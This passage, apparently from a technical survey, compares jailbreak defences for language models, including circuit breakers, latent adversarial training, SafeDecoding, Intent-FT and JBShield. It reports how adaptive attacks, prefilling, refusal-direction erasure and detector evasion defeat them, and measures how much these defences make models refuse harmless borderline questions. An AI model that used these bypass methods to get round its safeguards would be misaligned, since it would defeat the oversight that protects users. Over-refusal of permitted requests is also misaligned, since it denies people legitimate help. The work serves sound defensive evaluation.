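| Removing layers (LED) | What the model needs in order to refuse a plain request | Early, such as 4–6 in Llama2-7B |
| Copying weights (Zong and colleagues) | Which weights carry refusal into an untrained model | 8–11 |
| Altering hidden states (*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*) | Where a change can trigger a refusal | Intermediate |
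| Reading words (LED, Layer-AdvPatcher) | Where an agreeing or harmful word becomes likely | Late, from about layer 21 |

Much of the disagreement disappears if refusal develops in stages. Early layers would process the meaning of the request, middle layers would represent it as harmful, and late layers would produce the words of a refusal. The removal test would then identify the early layers, and the logit lens would identify the late ones because it can miss a decision that the model has not yet expressed as a word.

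*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) supports this account in a multilingual model that sends each token through only some of its parts. Adding a direction for harmfulness at layer 10 made a refusal word about 5.5 times more likely when the prediction was read at that layer. The effect faded within about two layers and was gone by layer 18. But adding the direction again for every generated token restored refusal with a recovery rate of 0.65, while blocking 4% of harmless requests. A signal from the middle layers can therefore produce a refusal over many tokens even when it does not change the next word.

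One disagreement is harder to explain by differences in method, because both sides compared hidden states. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks and plain harmful requests stay similar until the late layers, while Gao and colleagues found that they differ from the low layers onwards. Gao and colleagues attribute such conflicts to small samples, and showed that the results of two earlier analyses with 60 to 100 prompts of each type looked different with hundreds or thousands.

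However, a larger sample doesn't remove differences in wording. The LED paper compared near-identical versions of each prompt, whereas the ABD paper compared separate collections of prompts. A long AutoDAN story and a one-line request will differ in the early layers whether or not the model recognises the harm in both. LED's matched prompts are therefore better suited to showing when a jailbreak starts to suppress refusal, although the sample was small.

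The best layer for a defence need not be the one that normally carries refusal, as LED's edit of layer 13 suggested. In Llama-3.1-8B, TERM blocked about as many attacks when applied at layer 24 as at layer 12. The choice of layer mainly affected how many harmless requests the model still answered.

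## Fine-tuning defences

Fine-tuning looks for a change $\Delta$ to a model's weights $W$ that lowers the loss on a set of examples. LED is a restricted form of fine-tuning, because it allows changes only in a chosen set of layers $E$:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; L(W+\Delta), \qquad \Delta^l = 0 \text{ for every layer } l \notin E.$$

LED also differs from ordinary fine-tuning in computing the loss at several late layers.

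The simplest fine-tuning defence, training the model to refuse plain harmful requests, does little against jailbreaks on its own. When Yeo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way, the PAIR attack's success rate rose from 88% to 98%. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the same training cut DeepInception's success rate from 63% to 5%, but PAIR still succeeded every time. The team cites an earlier finding that safety training mostly teaches a model to open its reply with a stock refusal, so an attack only has to prevent that opening.

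### SafeDecoding and MoGU: changing the first tokens

A jailbroken model usually still assigns some probability to the opening words of a refusal. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) raise that probability using a second, more cautious copy of the model, which they call the "expert". To make it, they gave the original model 36 harmful requests in 18 categories, used GPT-4 to keep only the replies that refused, and fine-tuned the copy on those refusals with LoRA.

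Both models then process the user's prompt. For each of the first two tokens of the reply, SafeDecoding takes at least five tokens that rank high in both models and gives each token $x$ the score

$$P(x) = p(x) + \alpha\big(p'(x) - p(x)\big),$$

where $p$ is the original model's probability, $p'$ is the expert's, and $\alpha = 3$. From the third token on, the original model writes alone.

Suppose that a jailbreak leads the original model to give "Sure" a probability of 0.80 and "I", the start of "I cannot", a probability of 0.10. The expert gives them 0.55 and 0.35. The scores are

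$$P(\text{Sure}) = 0.80 + 3(0.55-0.80) = 0.05, \qquad P(\text{I}) = 0.10 + 3(0.35-0.10) = 0.85.$$

The reply begins with "I", although both models gave "Sure" a higher probability. The expert only has to be somewhat more likely to refuse than the original, because the formula amplifies the difference. On a harmless request, the two models should give similar probabilities, so the scores change little.

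On Vicuna-7B, SafeDecoding cut the success rate of PAIR from 88% to 4% and that of DeepInception from 100% to zero. These rates come from searching the model's responses for refusal phrases, but GPT-4's harmfulness ratings fell too, from 3.62 to 1.08 out of 5 for DeepInception. SafeDecoding lowered the MT-Bench score by 1% on Vicuna-7B and 5% on Llama2-7B, and increased the average time per token by 7% and 3% respectively.

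Changing only two tokens leaves the rest of the reply unprotected. In 31 of 250 responses (12%), the model first refused and then agreed to help. That is a substantial share, though Xu and colleagues call such cases rare. A search for refusal phrases would count all 31 as safe.

MoGU (Mixing of Glad and Unwilling Responders), also from 2024, fine-tunes one version of the model to comply and another to refuse. As Chen and colleagues describe it, a trained router sets how much each version contributes to the first few tokens, based on the prompt. A harmful prompt should shift the balance towards the unwilling version. If the router gives that version too much weight on a harmless prompt, the user may get a refusal.

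### Circuit breakers: redirecting harmful hidden states

Circuit breakers act on hidden states throughout the reply. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reason that attackers can phrase a prompt in countless ways, but a harmful answer requires similar hidden states whatever the prompt. Disrupting those states should therefore work against attacks the developers have never seen.

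The method needs two sets of text. One contains harmful requests and answers, which the team generated with an uncensored model. The other is a retain set of ordinary conversations whose hidden states should stay the same. A model with good safety training tends to refuse harmful requests before it reaches the hidden states that the team wants to change, so they removed the requests from some examples and trained on the harmful answers alone.

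Let $h$ be a hidden state in the original model and $h'$ the corresponding hidden state in the model under training. For a harmful text $x_s$ and a harmless text $x_r$, the losses are

$$L_s = \max\big(0,\; \cos(h(x_s), h'(x_s))\big), \qquad L_r = \lVert h(x_r) - h'(x_r)\rVert_2,$$

and at step $t$ of $T$ the total is

$$L = \alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)L_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_r.$$

All the weight is on $L_s$ at the start, and the two losses have equal weight by the end.

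Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the original model gives $h = (3, 4)$ on a harmful text. Before training, $h' = h$ and $L_s = 1$. If training turns $h'$ to $(4, 3)$, the cosine similarity is $24/25$, so the loss is 0.96. At $(4, -3)$ the two vectors are perpendicular and the loss is 0, so this loss no longer turns $h'$. If a harmless text's hidden state moves from $(1, 2)$ to $(1, 3)$, then $L_r = 1$, and training moves it back towards $(1, 2)$.

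These losses do not specify a refusal, so the model may produce nonsense instead of an apology. Zou and colleagues computed $L_s$ at layers 10 and 20 and trained LoRA matrices only in layers 0 to 20, so their method, like LED, leaves the last layers unchanged. Training took 20 minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

The average attack success rate (ASR) over nine attacks and a test without any attack fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B. MT-Bench scores fell by less than 1%. The ASR of prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, fell from 84.9% to 3.3% on Llama-3-8B, which suggests that the protection does not depend on those words. PAIR remained the most effective attack on Mistral-7B, with an ASR of 23.3%.

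The protection depends on the training data. Separate models trained on six categories of harm each resisted requests from their own category best. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over to other categories better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime.

The team also trained a small classifier to recognise harmful hidden states and stop the reply, without changing the model. This simpler method came fairly close to circuit breakers. With its threshold set to give a similar refusal rate on harmless requests, its average ASR over five tests was 14.3% on Mistral-7B, compared with 11.2% for circuit breakers, and 6.8% on Llama-3-8B, compared with 3.1%. However, the attacks did not target the classifier. The robustness of circuit breakers is also in dispute. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) broke them every time by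 optimising the model's input vectors directly.

### Latent adversarial training: refusing despite a disturbance

Latent adversarial training (LAT) also works on hidden states, but it trains the model to refuse. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, first search for a small disturbance $\delta$ to the hidden states $h$ of a harmful request that would make the model comply. They do this by minimising

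$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(Y_{\text{harm}} \mid h+\delta) - \log\big(1 - P(Y_{\text{safe}} \mid h+\delta)\big), \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon.$$

They then hold $\delta$ fixed and change the weights to minimise the same expression with the two replies exchanged:

$$L_{\text{defence}} = -\log P(Y_{\text{safe}} \mid h+\delta) - \log\big(1 - P(Y_{\text{harm}} \mid h+\delta)\big).$$

A further term keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations close to the original. The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the disturbance small, because an unlimited disturbance could force almost any output.

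Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to a refusal and 0.01 to the harmful answer. Without a disturbance, the defence loss is $-\ln 0.95 - \ln 0.99 \approx 0.06$, which leaves training little to correct. If the search finds a disturbance that changes the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.7, the loss becomes $-\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.3 \approx 2.81$. The next update then reduces this weakness, which ordinary refusal training would miss.

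Sheshadri and colleagues applied disturbances only to the prompt tokens, at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. They combined LAT with refusal training and similar disturbances to the input vectors. The table gives ASR in per cent for Llama3-8B. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, and here it also includes a GCG suffix.

| Attack | No defence | Refusal training | Combination with LAT |
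|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Refusal training again made PAIR more successful, but the combination reversed this. The Llama3-8B experiment didn't include a version that disturbs only the input vectors, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from disturbing the hidden states. The true success rates may also be lower than reported, because the team estimates that in some cases most of the successes its judge recorded were false alarms.

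The LAT combination lowered MMLU accuracy from 63.8% to 61.3%. It needed nine times as much computation as refusal training, but each training run took less than 12 hours on one GPU. On Llama2-7B, R2D2, a rival method that generates new GCG attacks during training, needed over 700 times as much computation as the LAT combination.

### Refusals of borderline questions

In their October 2026 comparison, Chen and colleagues found more side effects from circuit breakers and LAT than the designers' own tests, which found almost none. The table shows percentages, with the ASR averaged over seven attacks. The two sets of harmless requests are the same ones Chen and colleagues used to test SENTINEL.

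| Model | Defence | Average ASR | Refusals, ordinary requests | Refusals, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | None | 18.4 | 0.77 | 7.44 |
| Llama3-8B | Circuit breakers | 2.0 | 2.94 | 49.04 |
| Llama3-8B | LAT | 4.2 | 3.11 | 38.75 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 69.5 | 0.53 | 1.73 |
| Mistral-7B | Circuit breakers | 5.9 | 1.68 | 67.88 |
| Llama2-7B | None | 22.4 | 0.93 | 15.76 |
| Llama2-7B | MoGU | 4.1 | 9.48 | 62.47 |
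| Vicuna-7B | None | 54.4 | 0.53 | 5.34 |
| Vicuna-7B | MoGU | 9.7 | 12.69 | 49.33 |

On Llama3-8B, circuit breakers lowered the average ASR by 16 percentage points and raised refusals on OR-Bench by 42 points. LAT lowered the ASR by 14 points and raised refusals by 31. Mia and colleagues argue that the value of a defence is what it adds to the model's own safety training. By that standard, circuit breakers are more valuable on Mistral-7B, where they lowered the ASR by 64 points, although the resulting model refuses two thirds of the borderline questions.

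Circuit breakers and LAT raised refusals of ordinary requests by only one to two points, probably because both methods train on ordinary conversations to keep the model's behaviour the same. A harmless question about poisons or malware is more like the harmful training texts than those conversations, so training is likely to change the model's hidden states for it as well.

The designers' tests could easily miss this. Zou and colleagues included XSTest in their retain set, so it no longer fairly measures their model's over-refusal. They instead tested 500 requests that real users had sent to GPT-4, and the refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3-8B. Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones. The undefended Llama3-8B answered all of them and the model with LAT answered 99.8%, so these requests were evidently much easier than those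 in OR-Bench.

MoGU is the least attractive of the three because it refused about one ordinary request in ten. It also let through 29.67% of the AutoDAN prompts on Vicuna-7B, which suggests that long role-play texts can mislead its router.

Chen and colleagues ran this comparison to promote SENTINEL, which refused 29.70% of the OR-Bench questions on Llama3-8B, so over-refusal on this scale is not limited to fine-tuning. It matters most to services that receive many borderline questions, such as those for doctors or security researchers.

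### Deliberative alignment: reasoning about the policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes training a model to reason about a request and the company's safety policy before it answers. OpenAI used the method on its o-series reasoning models, beginning with o1.

Training starts from a reasoning model that has learned to be helpful but has seen no safety data. OpenAI gives this model a prompt $x$ together with the relevant policy text $s$, and the model produces its reasoning $z$ and an answer $y$. A second model that can read the policy filters out poor examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on what remains, which amounts to minimising

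$$-\log P(z, y \mid x), \qquad (z, y) \text{ generated from } (x, s).$$

Because $s$ is missing from the prompt, the model has to learn the policy's content to reproduce the reasoning. During the reinforcement learning stage that comes next, the second model rewards outputs that follow the policy.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks o1 a question in a simple letter-substitution cipher and tells it to answer without printing the decoded text. The model decodes the question in its private reasoning and finds a request for a payment method the police can't trace. It notes that the user wants to avoid detection and is trying to trick it, recalls that the policy forbids helping with wrongdoing, and refuses.

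The reasoning includes both steps of IA, since the model works out the user's intention and then decides how to respond. It also uses an explicit policy. Zhang and colleagues found that adding a policy to IA's prompt helped little, but a model can learn a detailed policy through training, without a longer prompt.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and refused fewer of the harmless prompts in XSTest. This is encouraging because most defences that make a model more resistant to jailbreaks also make it refuse more harmless prompts. But o1 differs from those models in much more than its safety training, so the comparison can't show how much deliberative alignment contributed.

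### Intention analysis in the weights

Yeo and colleagues compare training and prompting more directly. Their method, Intent-FT, fine-tunes a model to write down the user's intention before every answer. For 100 jailbreak prompts, a teacher model (DeepSeek-V3) saw both the jailbreak and the plain request behind it. It wrote reasoning that leads from one to the other, followed by a safe reply. The team added 500 harmless requests in the same format. With $I$ for the stated intention, training minimises

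$$-\log P(I \oplus Y \mid X).$$

For instance, the prompt $X$ might be a long story in which a character explains how to break into a house. The analysis $I$ would be a statement that the user wants instructions for a burglary, and the response $Y$ would be a refusal. The loss includes both $I$ and $Y$, so the model learns to identify the hidden request and refuse it. After training, a marker after each prompt triggers the analysis.

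The table compares Intent-FT with IA and with refusal training on plain requests. "Template and search" combines a hand-written jailbreak with a search for an effective suffix. In harmful fine-tuning, the attacker trains the model on 100 harmful requests and answers, and the defender mixes in ten safe examples. ASR in per cent was:

| Model | Attack | No defence | Refusal training | IA | Intent-FT |
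|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | PAIR | 88 | 98 | 32 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Template and search | 90 | 92 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prefilling | 41 | 23 | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful fine-tuning | 71 | 60 | 62 | 0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | PAIR | 99 | 100 | 89 | 22 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Template and search | 99 | 94 | 92 | 49 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Prefilling | 56 | 61 | 36 | 3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Harmful fine-tuning | 70 | 65 | 54 | 0 |
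| GPT-4.1-mini | PAIR | 98 | 96 | 60 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Template and search | 63 | 48 | 48 | 0 |

Intent-FT did better than IA in every row of the table. The gap was widest on Qwen-2.5-7B, where the IA prompt gave little protection against the two attacks that search for a working prompt. In the rest of the study, IA did better only against DeepInception on Qwen-2.5-7B, which succeeded 6% of the time with Intent-FT and never with IA.

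This is good evidence that training can protect a model better than the IA prompt, but weaker evidence that stating the intention is the reason. Intent-FT used jailbreaks in training, while the refusal training used only plain requests, so some of the gain may come simply from training on jailbreaks. A fair test would be to train a third model to refuse the same 100 jailbreaks without stating an intention.

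Without any jailbreak examples, the model still learned to state intentions from the harmless examples but remained easy to jailbreak. Sixty jailbreak examples were enough for strong protection. The model therefore has to learn how jailbreaks hide intentions, as well as how to state them.

Intent-FT also reduced ability less than the IA prompt did in most tests. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 2.2 points with Intent-FT and 6.0 with IA, although accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, fell slightly more with Intent-FT (4.8 points against 4.1). With Intent-FT, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini refused fewer XSTest prompts than they did undefended. Yeo and colleagues attribute this to the harmless examples and the absence of safety reminders. They also kept labels of "safe" or "harmful" out of the stated intentions, because a wrong label could trigger a needless refusal.

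#### Later methods

Several later methods train similar abilities in other ways. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses the model as its own teacher. The teacher refuses a plain harmful request, and the student learns to give the same refusal to the jailbreak version. The training set has 100 such pairs and no written intentions, so a direct comparison with Intent-FT would help show whether the intentions are necessary.

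*Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) trains models on "cunning texts", such as questions with a false premise or a play on words, and uses no safety data. The hope is that models that learn to look beneath the surface of these texts will do the same with jailbreaks.

Other work concerns reasoning models, which can reason their way past their own safety training. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) addresses this "self-jailbreak" by training Qwen3 models on safe responses to 15,000 harmful requests, far more data than Intent-FT used. *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains models to recover once their reasoning has become unsafe.

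*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with safety rewards that can be checked automatically. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, it raised the share of WildJailbreak attacks that the model resisted from 84% to 100%. This result means little without an over-refusal rate.

### Data, computing power and access

The defences differ widely in what a developer must supply:

| Defence | Data | Training | Extra work per request |
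|---|---|---|---|
| IA | None | None | A second reply |
| LED | 200 harmful requests with refusals; 500 jailbreaks to choose layers | 6.2 hours on one A100 | None |
| SafeDecoding | 36 harmful requests with the model's own refusals | LoRA | A second model for two tokens |
| Circuit breakers | Harmful texts and ordinary conversations | 20 minutes on one A100 | None |
| LAT | Harmful requests, each with a safe and a harmful reply; ordinary conversations | Under 12 hours on one A100 or H100 | None |
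| Intent-FT | 100 jailbreaks and 500 harmless requests, with intentions | Five passes through the data | A stated intention |
| Deliberative alignment | Policy text and a large set of prompts | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Reasoning before the answer |

Circuit breakers and LAT need harmful answers to update the model's weights, and a developer may not want to generate or store such answers. LED does not need them, but it took much longer to train than circuit breakers.

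IA is the only defence in the table that works through an ordinary chat interface. LED, circuit breakers and LAT require the model's weights and hidden states, so in practice only the developer can apply them to a closed model. Intent-FT needs fine-tuning access but not the weights, and Yeo and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4.1-mini. They had to use ten harmless examples for every jailbreak, instead of five, to avoid triggering the service's automatic moderation.

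Releasing the weights also lets attackers undo the training. Erasing the refusal direction produced far fewer harmful answers from models trained with Intent-FT than from the original models. Subtracting the direction more forcefully still produced harmful answers to a significant proportion of requests, although it made the models less accurate. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on questions about hazardous biology fell from 70.3% to 60.7%.

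## Defences under adaptive attack

Most published attack success rates (ASRs) for jailbreak defences come from static attacks. Adaptive attacks usually do much better.

### Twelve defences retested

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published adaptive tests of twelve defences. They attacked each defence with the methods they expected to work best, chosen from gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human testing. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had found success rates near zero.

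The twelve defences did not include Intention Analysis (IA) or Layer-specific Editing (LED). The most similar were RPO, which adds text to the prompt as IA does, and circuit breakers, which change the model's weights as LED does. The team tested only these two against jailbreaks. It tested the other ten against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user's wishes.

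| Approach | Defence | Result of the automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added text | RPO | 98% with reinforcement learning, 96% with gradients |
| Added text | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Training | Circuit breakers | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Success in every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
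| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| Secret check | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The benchmarks differ between rows, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. The result for circuit breakers is perhaps the most discouraging for LED, because both methods were meant to stop attacks absent from the training data.

These percentages reflect many attempts at each request. The reinforcement-learning attacker had 160, in 32 sessions of five. If the attempts were independent, a 2.4% chance of success on each would be enough for an ASR of 98%. But the attacker learned as it went, so its later attempts were probably better than its first ones. The team did not publish results for the same attack on models without RPO or circuit breakers, so its figures show that an attacker can break both defences, but not how much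 either one slows the attacker down.

MELON runs an AI agent a second time with a dummy task in place of the user's request and looks for actions that occur in both runs. This works best if the attacker doesn't know about the dummy task. When the attacker had full knowledge of the paper and the code, the attack success rate rose from 76% to 95%. IA's two instructions are also public, so an attacker could know them too.

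More than 500 people also took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. They solved all 40 challenges, although the organisers did not tell them which defence they faced, or whether there was one. People and the evolutionary search both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of them, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario while the search ran once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The competition covered only prompt injection, so it did not test RPO or circuit breakers.

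A static test can fail to detect vulnerability to adaptive attacks. On GPT-5 Mini, a standard prompt-injection template never succeeded, with or without a defence. The evolutionary search succeeded 75% of the time without a defence and between 47% and 81% of the time with one.

### JBShield before and after a new adaptive test

JBShield is a defence that reads and adjusts hidden states. It measures two signals in a prompt, the strength $s_t$ of harmful content and the strength $s_j$ of a jailbreak, and raises an alarm only if both are high:

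$$s_t \ge T_t \quad \text{and} \quad s_j \ge T_j.$$

A second component strengthens the first signal and weakens the second, which should push the model towards refusing.

According to *JBShield* (2025), the defence cut the average ASR of nine attacks on five models from 61% to 2%. This test was better than most because the designers generated new prompts against the defended model for five of the attacks, and also modified three attacks to target the defence itself. None of the three succeeded on Llama3-8B. The highest rate on any model was 18%, for an AutoDAN-based attack on Vicuna-7B.

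*Revisiting JBShield* (May 2026) reports very different results on the same Llama model. The researchers found neither public code nor a detailed description of the original adaptive attacks, so they designed their own. JBShield raises an alarm only when it detects both signals, so an attacker has to hide only one. Across five settings, the new attack got past the detector and drew a harmful answer 46.2% of the time on average and 53.4% at most. With the second component running, it still succeeded up to 30.7% of the time. When the researchers recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of examples, these maximums rose to 64.1% and 38.0%, so the weakness was not limited to one calibration.

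The rates exclude requests for which the search found no candidate prompt, which makes the attack look slightly stronger than it was. In the setting behind the 53.4% rate, the search produced candidates for 88 of 100 requests. Of these, 47 succeeded against the detector and 27 against the full defence, or 47% and 27% of all 100 requests.

The team's first attack, which ignored the detector, succeeded at most 6.1% of the time. If the team had stopped there, JBShield would have looked robust, even though the attacker had full access to the model. JBShield's original designers may have stopped testing too early.

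The same paper proposes a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely a prompt's hidden states line up with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. Harmless prompts form one cluster of readings and plain harmful prompts form another. If $d_+$ and $d_-$ are the distances to the two clusters, adjusted for how the 15 numbers normally vary together, RTV flags a prompt when

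$$\min(d_+, d_-) > T.$$

RTV therefore flags prompts that resemble neither kind. A plain harmful request lies close to its own cluster, so RTV does not flag it and relies on the model's training to make it refuse.

RTV flagged all 164 prompts produced by the attack on JBShield when its false-alarm rate was set at 5%, and 81% of them when the rate was set at 1%. The team then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design. The highest ASR was 7%, and the search took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield.

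However, an attacker could use PAIR instead, and RTV caught only 29 of 50 PAIR prompts. If just four of the 21 it missed produced harmful answers, ordinary PAIR would have a higher ASR than the attack designed for RTV. The tests also cover only one model, and a false-alarm rate of 5% would be high for a public chatbot.

### The tests that Intention Analysis and LED have passed

A generic-optimised attack is a harder test of a defence than a static attack, which reuses old prompts, but an easier one than an adaptive attack, which is designed for that particular defence. The evaluator runs a standard algorithm against the defended model without redesigning the algorithm. The new prompts in the original JBShield tests are an example.

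| Defence | Attacks | Tested by | Kind of test | ASR with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IA | DAN, SAP200, DeepInception | Zhang and colleagues | Static | 0–19.2% |
| IA | GCG suffix from undefended Vicuna models | Zhang and colleagues | Static | 0–4% |
| IA | AutoDAN | Zhang and colleagues | Probably static | 0–10.5% |
| IA | PAIR | Yeo and colleagues | Generic-optimised | 32–89% |
| LED | GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer, DeepInception | Zhao and colleagues | Probably static | 0–13.4% |
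| LED | GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN | DELMAN team | Unclear | 2.6% and 8.8% (averages for two models) |

Intention analysis (IA) did well in static tests and much worse in the test that used a generic optimised attack. *Exploring the Vulnerability of the Content Moderation Guardrail in Large Language Models* comes closest to an adaptive test. It reports that an attack aimed at intent recognition succeeded 87% to 97% of the time against IA-based defences on GPT-4o.

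The static tests are also out of date. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) compared 19 attacks, allowing each kind a fixed number of tries. With five tries per request, DAN prompts succeeded 95% of the time on Vicuna, but never on GPT-4o and only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4. Plain harmful requests succeeded more often on those two models, at 7% and 5%. The models' developers have probably trained them to resist well-known role-play prompts, so stopping DAN on a recent model is weak evidence that a defence works.

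The LED tests were probably static. Zhao and colleagues do not describe their procedure clearly, but their results for the perplexity filter suggest that they reused prompts. With the filter, the ASRs of PAIR, AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and DeepInception were identical to the undefended rates on both models. PAIR is partly random, so a new run would be unlikely to give exactly 85.0% again on one model and 2.1% on the other. The filter might have let every fluent prompt through, but the figures would match exactly only if the prompts and replies were also the same.

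None of these studies designed an attack specifically for LED, whereas Chen and colleagues did at least attempt this for their own defence, SENTINEL.

### What a fair adaptive test would include

For IA, the attacker should know both instructions and attack the complete two-stage system. In one version of the test, the attacker should see only the final answer. A version harder for the defence would reveal both replies and, on open models, the weights. Human testers would be especially useful because IA depends on how the model interprets a text, and people are good at writing misleading texts.

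For LED, the attacker should have the edited weights, since anyone who downloads the model would have them, and should know which layers the developer edited and which served as training targets. The test should compare GCG suffixes optimised on the edited model with suffixes optimised on the original. If the new suffixes succeeded far more often, that would mean much of LED's apparent protection comes from testing with outdated suffixes. The test should also include PAIR and human attackers, because a model can resist nonsensical suffixes and still comply with a harmful request presented in a well-written story.

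Nasr and colleagues also ask designers to spend time trying to break their own defence by hand and to make it easy for others to attack. IA is already easy for others to test because anyone can copy its prompts. The DELMAN team had to guess LED's training settings, and publishing the edited models would spare other outside testers from doing the same.

#### Budget

Luo and Han propose a measure that states the number of tries. For a set $D$ of harmful requests, let $I(Q_{d,n,v})$ be 1 if try $n$ with variant $v$ of an attack succeeds on request $d$, and 0 otherwise. Then

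$$\mathrm{ASR}_{@\text{max\_q}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} \max_{n,v}\, I(Q_{d,n,v}),$$

where the total number of tries per request may not exceed a fixed limit. An attack with more variants gets fewer repetitions of each.

The same limit should apply to a control without any attack. Luo and Han repeated 100 plain harmful requests at a setting that makes each reply partly random. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded at least once.

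| Tries per request | Vicuna | Llama3 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58 | 16 | 7 | 5 |
| 15 | 83 | 22 | 7 | 5 |
| 36 | 94 | 26 | 8 | 6 |
| 80 | 98 | 27 | 11 | 9 |

With 80 tries, TAP succeeded on 75% of the requests on Vicuna, a lower success rate than that of the plain requests. An ASR of 75% for TAP with IA or LED in place would therefore be weak evidence that TAP defeats the defence. The judge's false positives also accumulate over many tries, which is another reason to include the plain requests as a control.

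Ideally, evaluators would publish the ASR at every number of tries up to the limit. In the evolutionary search by Nasr and colleagues, success usually levelled off after 100 to 200 of the 800 queries allowed. But the right limit depends on the attacker's access to the model. One full GCG run of 500 steps, with 512 candidates per step, makes 256,000 queries. That is feasible on the attacker's own computer but hard to do unnoticed through a commercial service.

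#### Judge and controls

An automated attacker optimises whatever score it receives, so it also exploits the judge's mistakes. In the test of StruQ, the attacker scored well by repeating a phrase many times, which was not evidence of how robust the defence was. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all successful attacks by hand. A test of IA or LED should use one judge to guide the search and another to measure the result, and people should read at least a sample of the replies. Searching for refusal phrases would be a poor method for either judge. For IA, the main score should be based on the final answer, and harmful text in the first reply should be counted separately.

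The harmless requests must go through exactly the same system as the attacks. Otherwise, a developer could report the ASR from a strict setting and the over-refusal rate from a lenient one. XSTest or OR-Bench would cover borderline requests, and a set of ordinary tasks would cover the rest.

Two further comparisons would help interpret the results. Running the same attack with the same budget on the undefended model would show what the defence adds. Testing a simpler defence would show whether intention analysis or layer-specific editing is necessary. IA would be compared with a safety prompt that omits intention analysis, and LED with a LoRA model trained on the same refusals.

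A defence could pass such a test and still be insecure. If an attack fails on all 100 requests in a random sample, its true success rate could still be about 3%, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. A different attack might do far better, as the second team's results on JBShield show.

### The case for raising an attacker's cost

A defence that a determined attacker can break may still be useful if it stops casual attackers and slows the rest. Nasr and colleagues accept this for filters, which they call a "useful—but limited—component" of a broader defence.

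How much effort a defence adds for the attacker has to be measured. The table shows results for the evolutionary search on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The third column gives the median number of queries before the first success, counting only scenarios in which the search succeeded, and the last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

| Defence | ASR (%) | Queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed (%) |
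|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 13 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 99 | 14 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95 | 14 | 73 |
| PromptGuard | 94 | 21 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 90 | 22 | 59 |
| MELON | 89 | 20 | 58 |
| Protect AI | 90 | 30 | 39 |
| PIGuard | 71 | 46 | 39 |

The two defences that only add text barely hindered the attacker. PIGuard more than tripled the number of queries the attacker needed, but a computer program can easily send 46 queries, and PIGuard also cut the agent's ability to do ordinary work by nearly half.

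The human competition gave more mixed results. On one Gemini 2.5 Pro model, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. With PromptGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter can hardly help an attacker, so differences in participants' skill and effort probably explain the increase. They could also explain part of MELON's benefit.

Extra attempts matter most when somebody can notice them. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and that, after each failure, the operator blocks the attacker with probability $q$. The chance of a success before a block is

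$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)q}.$$

With $q = 0.05$, a defence that lowers $p$ from 10% to 1% reduces this chance from 69% to 17%. With $q = 0$, the attacker eventually succeeds in both cases, and the defence only delays that success.

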